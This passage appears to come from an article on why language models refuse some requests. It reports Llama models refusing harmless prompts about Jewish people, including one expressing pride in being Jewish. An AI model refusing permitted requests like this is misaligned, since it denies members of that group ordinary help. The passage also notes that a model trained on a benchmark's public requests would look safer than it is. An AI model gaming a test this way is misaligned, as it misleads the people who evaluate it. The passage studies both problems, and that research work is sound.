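Refusals of harmless prompts are better evidence of uneven training, because the two judges agreed closely on those. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, nearly twice its overall rate of 9%. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who had expressed pride in being Jewish. A model could learn this if most of the training examples that mentioned Jewish people were hateful requests it should refuse. Adding harmful examples about a group would then make the model safer but less useful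 to members of that group.

None of this measures a gap between open-weight and closed models, because the audit included no closed ones.

### What undisclosed data leave untested

The first step in testing whether training data explain the gap on fraud would be to count the fraud examples used to train a strict closed model, such as Claude, and a compliant open-weight one, such as Mistral Large 3. Neither Anthropic nor Mistral publishes the data needed for that count. Mistral's model may have been trained on few refusals of fraud, on many examples of helping with borderline requests, or on plenty of refusals whose effect later training weakened. Its public weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

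Researchers can retrain an open-weight model and see what changes. For example, they could train the refusals out of GLM 5.1 and test whether it can correctly answer the few virology questions it refused. Claude's weights aren't public, so when Claude refuses a virology question, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed the relevant text from pretraining, trained the model to refuse, or did both.

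Undisclosed training data also make it hard to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's requests. SORRY-Bench's requests are public, and a model trained to refuse those exact requests would look safer than it is. The Allen Institute removed post-training examples that overlapped heavily with its own evaluation sets. Outsiders can inspect the data it published, but they can't inspect the training data for GPT-5.5 or most open-weight models.

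Olmo 3 is probably the best model for investigating this question now. Its data and intermediate versions are public, so researchers could remove the safety examples for one harm at a time and retrain. If removing the fraud examples made the model refuse far fewer fraud requests, gaps in safety data would become a much more plausible explanation for Mistral's results. Testing that explanation on the closed models would still require their developers' cooperation.
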